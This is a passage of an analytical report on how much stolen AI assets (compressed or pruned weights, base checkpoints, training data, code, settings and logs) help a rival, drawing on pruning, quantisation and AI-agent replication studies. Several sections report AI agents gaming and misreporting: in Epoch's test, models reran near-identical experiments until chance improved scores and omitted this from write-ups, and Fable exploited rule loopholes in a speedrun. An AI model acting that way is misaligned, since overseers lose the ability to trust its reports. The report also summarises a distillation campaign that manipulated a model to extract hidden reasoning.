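Long reasoning is even more fragile. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing a few layers can ruin it while performance on knowledge tests stays stable, and that a little fine-tuning hardly helps. Heavier retraining doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Shrestha and colleagues tested the half-depth Llama that NVIDIA had retrained on 94 billion tokens, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its baseline. By contrast, the model Muralidharan and colleagues made by narrowing every layer scored 51.3% on the same test, slightly above the full model's 48.5%.

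Many large models use a mixture-of-experts structure, which tolerates some losses much better. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, deleted half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, without retraining it. The model kept 92.8% of its accuracy on mathematics and programming. When they deleted half the layers instead, the model solved less than a tenth as many problems as the original, even with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each.

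Someone missing a random half of the experts would do worse, because Song and Zheng examined the whole model to choose which ones to delete. Counting solvable problems can also understate the damage. With 80% of the experts gone, the model could still solve 27 of 30 competition problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, against the original's 29. But it had to generate about 60 times as much text as the original to reach 90% of the original's coverage.

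The largest model in these pruning experiments has 122 billion weights, and the retrained ones started with 24 billion or fewer. We can therefore only guess whether a company could repair an incomplete copy of a frontier model. If early layers were missing, the company would probably do better to train its own model.

### A compressed copy

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually release models at 16 or 8 bits per weight and often compress them further to run them more cheaply. A quantised model still has all its parts, unlike a pruned one, but its weights are less precise.

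Models lose little performance when their weights are compressed to 4 bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) tested R1 at its full 671 billion weights, so the evidence extends beyond small models. A 4-bit version showed no significant loss on most reasoning tests compared with the official 8-bit version, and a carefully designed 3-bit version came close to the 4-bit one. Models distilled from R1 were less robust. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the smaller ones lost around one point at 4 bits, but classes 3 bits as risky, meaning a loss of 3% or more.

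Stronger compression works less reliably. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a Qwen2 model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training on a billion tokens, it had lost only 1.6% on MMLU. A 7-billion-weight model at 1.52 bits per weight scored 48.5 after much less retraining, whereas Alibaba reported about 70 for the original. The researchers suggest that larger models may tolerate even stronger compression, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test what a large compressed model could do.

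In a real case from January 2024, an anonymous user posted "Miqu", a model with 70 billion weights, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in versions compressed to between about 2 and 5 bits per weight. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an older Mistral model, which the company had built on Llama 2. Hobbyists soon ran it and converted it back to 16 bits to fine-tune it and merge it with other models, so compression had hardly reduced the leak's value. The leak became less valuable in April, when Meta released Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, a stronger model that anyone could download legally.

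So a company that guards only the full-precision weights leaves most of the model's value exposed. RAND's point that a large file is easier to protect also applies less to a compressed copy, which may be a quarter of the size.

### A checkpoint from before post-training

A thief might also take a complete base model. It runs immediately, but it is a poor assistant and reasons poorly. It has had no safety training, which may suit a thief with harmful aims.

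DeepSeek's V3-Base scored 64 points lower on AIME than R1, the model DeepSeek built from it. By its own account, DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's training, on top of about $5.6 million for V3, nearly all of which went on pretraining. A thief who took V3-Base would therefore have saved about 95% of the combined cost of the final training runs.

That thief would still have needed to know how to do the other 5%. The $294,000 doesn't include salaries or the research that led to a working method. Until DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, a base model was worth much less to a company that didn't know how to train reasoning models. Now that open-weight developers publish detailed accounts of their post-training, a stolen base model is easier to finish training.

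*Ministral 3* describes how Mistral turned its base models directly into reasoning models. Mistral started with SFT on reasoning traces, then did RL on mathematics, code and visual problems, then RL on general tasks, and finally trained on preferences between answers. With SFT alone, the smallest model repeated itself and often never stopped, so Mistral had to train it on a stronger model's token probabilities. A thief might run into similar problems and not know how to solve them.

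Some of the ability that RL brings out is already in the base model. Song and Zheng compared the base and post-trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, giving each many attempts per problem. The base version solved more problems on one mathematics test and fewer on another. Even a less skilled team may therefore be able to bring out some of that ability with RL.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would save less computation, but the model might not be much weaker. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model with 4.5 billion weights, trained from scratch, scored 66.0% after a complete run of 250 billion tokens and 67.3% after a separate complete run of 500 billion. A checkpoint taken halfway through the longer run would probably score lower than 66.0%, because developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which usually improves the model. A thief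 could also reduce the learning rate, over a shorter period, but would have to choose it carefully because a bad choice can make the model forget what it has learned.

The share of training that comes after the base checkpoint has grown since R1. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training its V3.2 model had taken more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had gone much further by July 2025. In its launch presentation for Grok 4, RL used about as much computing power as pretraining. If post-training takes a share *r* of the total, a stolen base model saves

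$$1 - r$$

of the final run. That is about 95% for R1, at most 91% for V3.2 and about half for Grok 4. Companies publish few figures of this kind, and these are already old by the field's standards, so the current share at the leading companies may be higher still.

A stolen checkpoint may save a different share of calendar time than of computing power. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a thief with the base checkpoint would have saved about 84% of the time. RL is harder to speed up with more chips, because the model has to finish long attempts before it can learn from them. RL may therefore become the slowest part of training for a company with plenty of chips, and a stolen base model would then save a smaller share of the time than of the computing power.

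A rival could avoid much of that delay by copying the results of RL, as DeepSeek did when it trained other models on R1's outputs. A thief with a base model could fine-tune it on answers collected through an ordinary customer account. The base model would supply the broad knowledge that fine-tuning on answers mostly fails to transfer, and the answers would supply the reasoning habits that the base model lacks. *Ministral 3* gives some support for this approach, since Mistral found that stronger teachers kept improving its models in post-training, though not in pretraining.

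It is less clear how much of this would work at the frontier. Leading companies increasingly use RL to teach models long tasks with tools, and even the best student in *CoT-Proxy* fell well short of its teacher on such tasks. If training on a model's answers doesn't transfer those gains well, the thief has to pay for the RL too, and a base model stolen from a company that spends half its training budget on RL is worth much less than V3-Base would have been.

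## Experiments that change only the training data

Most of the text in a pretraining set comes from web pages that anyone can copy, but developers work hard to select it, and the selection alone can change a model's test scores by tens of points. But a rival can often repeat the selection from a good description, so a stolen pretraining corpus is worth less than one would expect from those scores. Small post-training sets are harder to replace, especially sets of tasks that come with automatic checks. A rival may be able to buy users' conversations with a model instead of stealing them.

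### From public text to a training set

Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's web data from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Simple rules against spam, fragments and non-English text removed 85% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and quality into 480 groups and decided how often to use each group in training. In one example, the worst 40% of documents never appear and the best 5% appear seven times.

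One team looked for a good mixture of topics by training many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures and using the results to predict which would work best. The mixture it chose contained far more science and software than the web does. The order of the data also matters, so developers keep their best text and their worked problems for the last part of pretraining, called midtraining. They also use other models to rewrite web pages or invent problems, and they pay specialists to write answers that don't exist on the web.

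Private text makes a corpus harder to replace. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (August 2026) relayed a report by The Information that AI companies were buying other firms' internal chats, emails, meeting recordings and code histories. A rival can't download this material, although it may be able to buy similar data.

### How much a filter is worth

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up the first large test of this kind in *DataComp-LM*. They ran 416 experiments across five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights. At each scale, they fixed the training code and settings and varied only the data, most of which came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text.

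Among models with about 7 billion weights, each trained on 280 billion tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the quality filter. The best filter nearly doubled the margin over the 25% expected from guessing. It was a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad pages. People's judgements of quality were little help in picking good text.

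A model trained for longer on their best dataset, for 2.6 trillion tokens in all, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 66% and took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because Meta used its own code and settings. Meta also trained Llama 3 far past the point where extra text brings large gains, so a model trained on much less of Meta's text might also have come fairly close to Llama 3's score.

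The pool takes up 370 terabytes compressed, while the classifier is a small file. A thief who took only the classifier could run it on Common Crawl and recover much of the benefit. A rival could also search for its own filter at little cost. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that results at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion weights, rising to 0.96 for results at 1.4 billion weights. A run at the smallest scale takes 26 chip-hours, or about $50 at $2 per chip-hour.

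### The last 100 billion tokens

Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of its training tokens. Ettinger and colleagues tried several data mixes of that size and changed nothing else. The table gives average scores on groups of tests.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
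| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

In the released 7-billion-weight model, midtraining raised the mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8. The falling learning rate may explain part of that, but the mix without mathematics went through the same process and reached only 27.5, so most of the gain probably came from the data. (The mixes in the table started from an earlier checkpoint, so the match isn't exact.)

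A dataset can also look better than it is because it contains test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets inside well-known public collections. Removing them lowered scores on some tests, made no difference on others, and raised the score on one mathematics test. The researchers removed test questions from their final data mix before training on it.

As plain text, the midtraining mix would fill roughly half a terabyte, compared with about 26 terabytes for the main pretraining mix, so it is the obvious choice for a thief who can take only part of the corpus.

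Finding the mix took many trials but little money. For mathematics alone, the team tested 25 sources in 80 short runs and kept five. If each run used 10 billion tokens on the 7-billion-weight model, each took about 360 chip-hours and all 80 together cost less than $60,000. The mathematics average then rose from 47.4 to 57.1 over five rounds of full-length tests. A company that tests on larger models would pay far more, but a thief might still gain more from saving months of staff time than from avoiding the computing bill.

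### The sixfold saving in tokens

Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model performs nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The data doesn't account for all of this result. Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap with the best open models of its size, though Epoch AI described Olmo 3 as beating them. The later version, Olmo 3.1, scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME against Qwen3's 70.9, but it was about 10 points behind on GPQA and 7 on LiveCodeBench.

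The two models also differ in architecture, training code and RL method. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on many languages, whereas Olmo's web text is all English, so some of Qwen3's extra tokens went toward abilities that these tests don't measure. Olmo 3 also learned from other companies' models. QwQ-32B generated most of the roughly 750,000 mathematics solutions in the largest part of Olmo's SFT data, and R1 and three OpenAI models generated other material. The sixfold figure excludes the tokens used to train those models. Better data could therefore have contributed at most a factor of six, unless one of the other differences put Olmo at a disadvantage.

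### Rebuilding a dataset from its description

Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use three datasets that had licence restrictions, so they made their own versions. They followed the published method of having a model rewrite public web pages or code, but used a different model. The table shows how many points short training runs on each version added to a test score.

| Original dataset | Test | Gain from original | Gain from rebuilt version |
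|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | MATH | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| | GSM8K | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MATH | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| | GSM8K | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| SwallowCode | HumanEval | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The rebuilt mathematics sets were as good as the originals, though one was also larger. The rebuilt code set gave about half the gain of the original, but using two and a half times as much of it raised the gain to 13.5. So when a dataset consists of text that a model has rewritten, the rewriting instructions are nearly as useful as the dataset to anyone who can pay to run the model. The instructions are also much easier to steal, since they are only a page or two long.

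### Small sets for post-training

The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's students would fit in about 18 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Sets of this size can differ greatly in quality. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight student separately on three large collections of reasoning examples. Its average score on twelve tests rose from 24.0 to 42.1 with a set of 1.4 million examples, to 47.3 with a set of 1 million, and to 55.3 with their own set of 1.2 million. The sets also came from different teachers, so the questions don't explain all of the difference.

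Guha and colleagues picked five sources of questions from 62 candidates and drew every question in their best set from those five. They then kept the questions that a model rated hardest or answered at greatest length, which improved results by about 4% to 6% over a random choice. They found no rule that predicted which sources would work, and simple questions invented by a model did as well as ones that people had written with care. The result of the search is little more than a list of five names, but it is worth stealing because, without such a rule, a rival would otherwise have to repeat the search.

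A small set of training examples can quickly add a narrow skill. Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more that taught the model to follow exact instructions, such as a word limit. Its score on a test of that skill rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while its mathematics score didn't change.

A dataset's value can also depend on knowing how to use it. An Olmo 3 model got worse when Ettinger and colleagues gave it further SFT on Qwen3's answers. They then paired the same kind of answers with deliberately poorer ones and trained their models to prefer the better of each pair. That stage raised the 32-billion-weight model's AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7. A thief who stole only the answers and tried ordinary SFT might have concluded that they were useless.

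### Tasks with automatic checks

Good prompts are often harder to get than answers, and Lambert singled out prompts with carefully designed environments for later RL. An environment has to include a task, whatever the model needs to attempt it, and a way of checking the result that the model can't cheat.

This takes little work for some subjects. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the tests for programming problems and used short programs to generate puzzles together with their solutions. A long office or engineering task takes more work, because someone has to build a working copy of the software, invent realistic jobs and decide what counts as finishing them.

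An environment can be reused more than a stored answer can, because the model makes new attempts each time and learns from its mistakes. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, with the same tasks. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and a score for following unfamiliar instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance was still improving when they stopped. The extra training cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and a thief with the tasks but no chips would have gained none of this improvement.

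A set of tasks has little value for training a model that can solve nearly all of them or almost none. Stolen environments are therefore most useful to a rival slightly behind the leader. It is hard to say how much better one company's tasks are than another's. Guha and colleagues didn't test data for RL, and Olmo's extra 21 days show only the value of training longer on one set of tasks.

Outside contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor also hold some of this material. They recruit people to write and check training examples, often for several competing developers, so an intruder at one contractor might reach the work of several companies. The files would contain the tasks and show what each client is trying to teach its next model. But an exposed file helps a rival only if it reaches a team that can train on it, and it is much harder to establish that this happened than that the file was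 exposed.

### Conversation logs

Human review also creates copies of users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, based on leaked internal documents and real prompts that the news site 404 Media had seen. This documented leak was to journalists and is not evidence that a competitor gained anything.

A rival may be able to buy the same kind of material that a leak would provide. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers do. They pass customers' requests to American models and can keep a copy of everything that goes through. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of them sell these logs. Uren (2026), in *America won't beat the distillation ecosystem*, suggested that Chinese AI companies might be subsidising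 the trade by buying the logs, though this is a conjecture about motive and not a documented payment. Reselling access seems to be common. In October, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cited an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

Someone who buys a model's logs gets its answers without attacking its API. The requests come from customers doing real work, so the provider can't spot them by looking for someone who is collecting training data. In September 2026, Martindale (2026) wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks might be simple to stop but that buying third parties' conversations "remains an elusive vector". The campaign that OpenAI described at the end of that month was a direct attack. According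 to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating the model and had no direct access to stored conversations.

An AI company could also produce such logs itself. Gordeev (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profile*, reported Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. A company that did this would have its own customers' questions and Claude's answers to them. In *When "training data" starts looking a lot like theft*, claudenews (2026) adds that some of the answers allegedly went back into the companies' own systems. claudenews also asks how much of this Anthropic saw directly and how much it inferred from traffic patterns, which is a fair question because Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party.

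Experiments suggest that ordinary conversations are a mediocre source of general ability. In the 2023 imitation study, models trained on shared conversations learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues took only the users' prompts from two public collections of conversations, one of them with ChatGPT, had R1 answer them, and added up to 100,000 examples to their reasoning set. The score on a test of chat quality rose from 19.0 to 38.5, though several unrelated additions also raised it, to between 27 and 34. The mathematics score stayed level, and one of the two programming scores fell by 7 points.

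Logs of coding sessions are probably more useful, because they contain the commands a model issued and their results. In *CoT-Proxy*, student models improved considerably by learning from a closed teacher's actions alone. A reseller whose customers are mostly programmers would collect many such sessions, on problems those customers needed solved.

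## Tests of how far code, recipes, settings and logs speed up replication

Working training code gives a thief the full benefit of the methods in it, provided the thief has suitable chips to run it on. A thief with only a description has to turn it back into code, which AI agents did badly in tests from 2025. Newer agents do much better and sometimes find most of an improvement without any help, so code for small, quickly tested ideas has lost some of its value. Code for methods that are new and slow to test has probably kept more. Common settings are easy to work out without stealing anything. The case for stealing training logs rests mostly on argument rather than test results.

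### From a hint to a working script

Researchers can simulate the theft of an idea on a small scale by giving an AI agent some of the information behind a known advance and measuring how much of the advance the agent reproduces.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known improvements in training speed. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, in 21 successive records, each published with its full training script. The researchers gave the agent the script for one record and asked it to match the next, and repeated this for 19 records. The agent received either no further help or one or more of three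 hints: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code), a description in prose, or a short paper. Its score was the share of the speed-up it recovered, similar to the share of the capability gap recovered in distillation experiments.

For example, if the old record was ten minutes and the new one was eight, an agent that managed nine recovered half of the speed-up. The table gives the average percentage of the speed-up recovered, and the ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

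| Help given | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| Prose description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

Pseudocode helped OpenAI's o3-mini about twice as much as either kind of prose, but the other agents mostly couldn't use it. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs, whereas without a hint it often left the script unchanged. The same stolen description can therefore help one recipient a lot and set another back.

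The full script, by contrast, recovers nearly all of the speed-up. When Zhao and colleagues reran the contestants' scripts on their own machines, they got almost exactly the original times. But they used the same type of chip, and some of the speed-ups exploit particular hardware, so a thief with different chips would have had to adapt the script somewhat.

In another test, o3-mini had to reproduce each record starting from its own previous attempt instead of the contestants' script. With all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the contestants' script, it recovered about 60% of the second. Its shortfalls compounded quickly, which suggests that a list of a competitor's techniques is much less useful than the codebase that already combines them, at least to an agent this weak.

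*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to the theft of research reports. Agents received 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, plus clarifications from the papers' authors, and had to rebuild the experiments from scratch without using the authors' own code. An AI judge checked the results against 8,316 requirements. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

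o1 scored 43.4% on a lighter version of the test that only checks whether the code looks correct. Writing plausible code was evidently much easier than producing working experiments.

The human score gives a rough idea of how useful the code behind a published method is. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers. A thief with the code would save that time, which isn't much for one technique. But a frontier recipe combines many techniques, and the thief would also skip the work of getting them to work together.

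### Newer agents need less help

All these scores come from models that are now far behind current ones. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites a measure of the longest tasks that agents can complete in half of their attempts, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. It rose from 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 2026. By April 2026, the NanoGPT leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

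The AI company Prime Intellect has run two larger experiments on another track of the same competition. This track counts training steps instead of minutes, and contestants may change only the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), a few related settings and the starting weights. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in spring with knowledge of the human records. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, Opus needed 2,930 steps, beating a human result of 2,990.

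In the second test, in August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports on 18 models working without internet access. The models started from a well-tuned script that took 3,290 steps, and their only information about better methods was that one existed. The best public result was by then 2,600 steps. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting script and that result. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%.

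The record-holder's script would still give a rival whatever part of the gap the rival's agent could not close. A rival using Fable 5 would have gained the last 18% of the improvement. It would also have saved nearly nine days on eight chips, or about $3,300 at $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of running Fable. A rival using DeepSeek V4 Pro would have gained almost 90% of the improvement.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In spring, when it knew the human records, it beat the human result, but in August, without them, it only got down to 3,234 steps. Much of the difference may come from the smaller budget in August, when the run lasted only about a day on eight chips, so the comparison may not show how much the records helped. Prime Intellect even suspects that the earlier agents concentrated too much on existing solutions, which left them with few new ideas. Fable 5, working offline,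 comfortably beat the spring record of 2,930 steps only a few months after Opus had set it, so a thief who took that record's script in spring would soon have had an outdated one.

Two things limit how far these results apply. Everything that worked resembled methods already in the literature, so the models' training data probably included something close to the hints. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that tricks from such a small model would help a large one.

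A contestant invented the optimiser Muon for this competition in October 2024. It cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, and METR notes that GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it. If a company had discovered Muon and kept it secret, a thief could have stolen it by copying a few dozen lines of code.

### Knowing about a method without having its code

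Fable 5 did far worse when the target was a method it could not have read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

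Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison, which doesn't adjust for Sol's method making training slower, gives 35%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out, so anyone relying on such agents would have to check every result.

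Before Epoch finished, two newer models came out that apparently did know SDPO from their training data, but neither matched the original paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up.

The newer models differ from the older ones both in knowing the idea and in being more capable in general, and the test can't separate the two effects. A further run avoids part of this problem, because Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. Fable 5 still fell short of the paper's result. A complete description therefore did not give this agent the full benefit of the method, although this evidence covers only one method and very few runs.

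Fable 5.1's failure also shows what code adds to an idea. When its first attempts went badly, it couldn't tell whether the method was poor or its implementation was wrong. A thief with the original code could have run it to find out. Even without the code, a thief who knew that a competitor had used SDPO in a successful product would have had good reason to keep looking for a bug.

Fable 5 reached 82% on the optimiser but failed on post-training. The optimiser tricks were close to published work, and an agent could test a change quickly on a tiny model. SDPO was new to the agents, and they had far fewer chances to find something equally good by experiment. This suggests that, if the same holds at larger scale, stealing a secret helps most when nothing similar has been published and each experiment is slow or expensive. Much of what frontier companies have learned about long RL runs probably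 fits that description.

Writing the code is no longer the main obstacle. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, discusses two case studies in which agents spent six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Similarly, in Prime Intellect's traces, almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, and the best models tested them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. A stolen recipe spares its holder that work because someone else has already established which ideas are sound.

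### Settings

A few numbers can be expensive to discover and very easy to steal. *Predictable Scale*, a study of the learning rate and batch size, is an example of how much work can go into them. *Predictable Scale* (2025) gives a formula called Step Law for the best learning rate *η* and batch size *B* (in tokens), based on the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

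For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. To find the formula, the researchers trained some 3,700 models over nearly a million chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its settings gave results within 0.1% of the best found by an exhaustive search.

If a company had done this work in secret, a thief could have memorised a $2 million result in a minute. Because the work is public, a stolen learning rate for ordinary pretraining is now worth little.

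A rival can also search for its own settings without testing them on a full-size model. A technique called μP keeps the best learning rate roughly constant as a network gets wider, so developers can tune a small model and use the same rate for a large one. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) cites a case in which settings from a model with about 40 million weights worked for one with 6.7 billion. The search added roughly 7% to the computing bill. At that rate, tuning for a $10 million run like GLM-4.5's would cost about $700,000, and stealing the settings would save at most that much. The figure could be lower, because the small model need not grow in proportion to the large one.

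Settings also don't transfer reliably to other recipes. According to the same work, the best learning rate depends on the optimiser and on the schedule by which the rate falls during training. Step Law assumes a schedule in which the rate rises gradually for 2,000 steps, then declines smoothly to a fixed minimum. Someone who copied a competitor's learning rate but used another optimiser might do worse than with a public default.

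This dependence also makes a stolen optimiser hard to value. If its inventors tuned it carefully but compared it with a badly tuned older one, part of the reported gain came from the tuning, and a rival could get that part by tuning the optimiser it already has. Prime Intellect's August experiment reduces this problem by starting from a tuned script. The best public result from that starting point saves 21% of the training steps, which is useful but far less than the several-fold savings needed to make up for a large shortage of chips.

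Learning rate and batch size are the easy cases because so many people have studied them. A company's full configuration also includes choices that have no comparable public formula, such as how to keep a long RL run stable or when to introduce each kind of data. Those choices are probably the ones worth stealing, but nobody has estimated their value to a thief, as *Predictable Scale* makes possible for a learning rate.

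### Logs and failed experiments

Besides measurements, training logs often contain the team's notes on what went wrong and what it tried next. Meta published such a logbook for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it released in May 2022.

The logbook mostly records problems. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months and to replace more than 100 machines. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates that the job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. Sometimes the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. At one point the team switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall and switched back.

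If a reader of the log could have avoided every interruption, the same run would have taken 41% to 48% less time. The real saving would be far smaller, because knowing about another team's hardware failures doesn't prevent new ones. The notes on instability are more useful, since another team could start with the gentler settings that Meta found by trial and error. Notes on small experiments that misled the team are also more useful, because a rival could otherwise discover the limits of transferring small-scale results only by paying for large runs. A talk on OPT-175B at the @Scale engineering conference listed those limits among its topics.

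Much of this knowledge is now common. Meta's largest Llama 3 run suffered 419 failures in 54 days, and software recovered from about 99% of them. Argonne National Laboratory's August 2026 course *Pretraining LLMs* covered lessons from real runs on its supercomputers, including how to save checkpoints and restart automatically after a failure. A log from a frontier run would still cover problems that few outsiders have experienced, because they appear only with tens of thousands of chips or in long RL runs.

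A log could also help a rival check its copy of a stolen recipe. The rival could compare its error with the original run's at each step and notice a bug on the first day instead of after the run. With a log for SDPO, Fable 5.1 might have realised that its implementation was faulty. This benefit is plausible, but no experiment here measured it.

Records of failed experiments seem even more attractive, since experiments take most of the budget. Meta AI estimated in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that experimentation in some cases takes up to ten times as much computing as the final model. Knowing what failed could spare a rival some of that computing.

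Prime Intellect's traces give reason to distrust such a list, because a negative result there applied only to the recipe in which the agent had tested it. Bugs in Grok 4.5's own code twice led it to reject a technique that works. Opus 5 retried a setting under a changed recipe and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 had to remove two components of an earlier record after another change made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

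A thief who reads "we tried this and it failed" may therefore abandon something that would have worked. The note is much more useful with the failed experiment's code and settings, which let the thief check whether the test was sound and how closely the recipe resembles the thief's own. For the same reason, records of failed experiments are more useful to a rival with a similar recipe than to one that builds its models differently.

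### Whether coding agents make stolen code more valuable

There is a good argument that coding agents make code hardly worth stealing. If an agent can write in a few days what used to take a team months, stealing the code saves only a few days. Prime Intellect's August results support this for a single script, since Fable 5 recovered most of the improvement without seeing the script.

The opposite argument is that AI agents make stolen code easier to use. A company writes its training pipeline for particular chips and for internal tools that the thief doesn't have. Adapting it used to require engineers who understood such code. An agent can now read it, adapt it to other hardware and test each part separately.

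Agents can also improve code that already works. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable started from the fastest known script for training a small image classifier and cut its training time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement. Some of Fable's apparent gains came from exploiting loopholes in the rules, and people had to regrade its work.

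Each argument is right about a different part of the code. Some code, such as the programs that load data or restart failed jobs, took labour but little computing power to produce, and agents make it cheap to replace. Other code records choices that the company could make only after expensive tests, such as which attention design stays stable at full size. Agents don't make those tests much cheaper, because the cost is in the chips, but they do make it easier to find the important choices in a large stolen codebase and carry them over. Routine code will therefore probably keep losing value, while code that records the results of large-scale tests will probably keep its value or gain.

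Agents help a government or company with plenty of chips but few experienced engineers more than they help a large AI company, which already has engineers who could make sense of a competitor's code. The agents supply some of the missing skill, but the exaggerated write-ups in Epoch's test show that they don't supply all of it.

The thief also needs access to a good agent. Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. That may slow some rivals, but Moonshot can use its own model, Kimi K3, which closed more than half of the optimiser gap.

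All the measurements behind these arguments come from single scripts or single papers. Zhao and colleagues point out that harder tests would span whole codebases and more than one machine. Frontier training involves both, and its mistakes are harder to trace and cost more to repeat, so working code may well save more time than the small experiments imply.

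## The distillation campaigns reported by companies and governments

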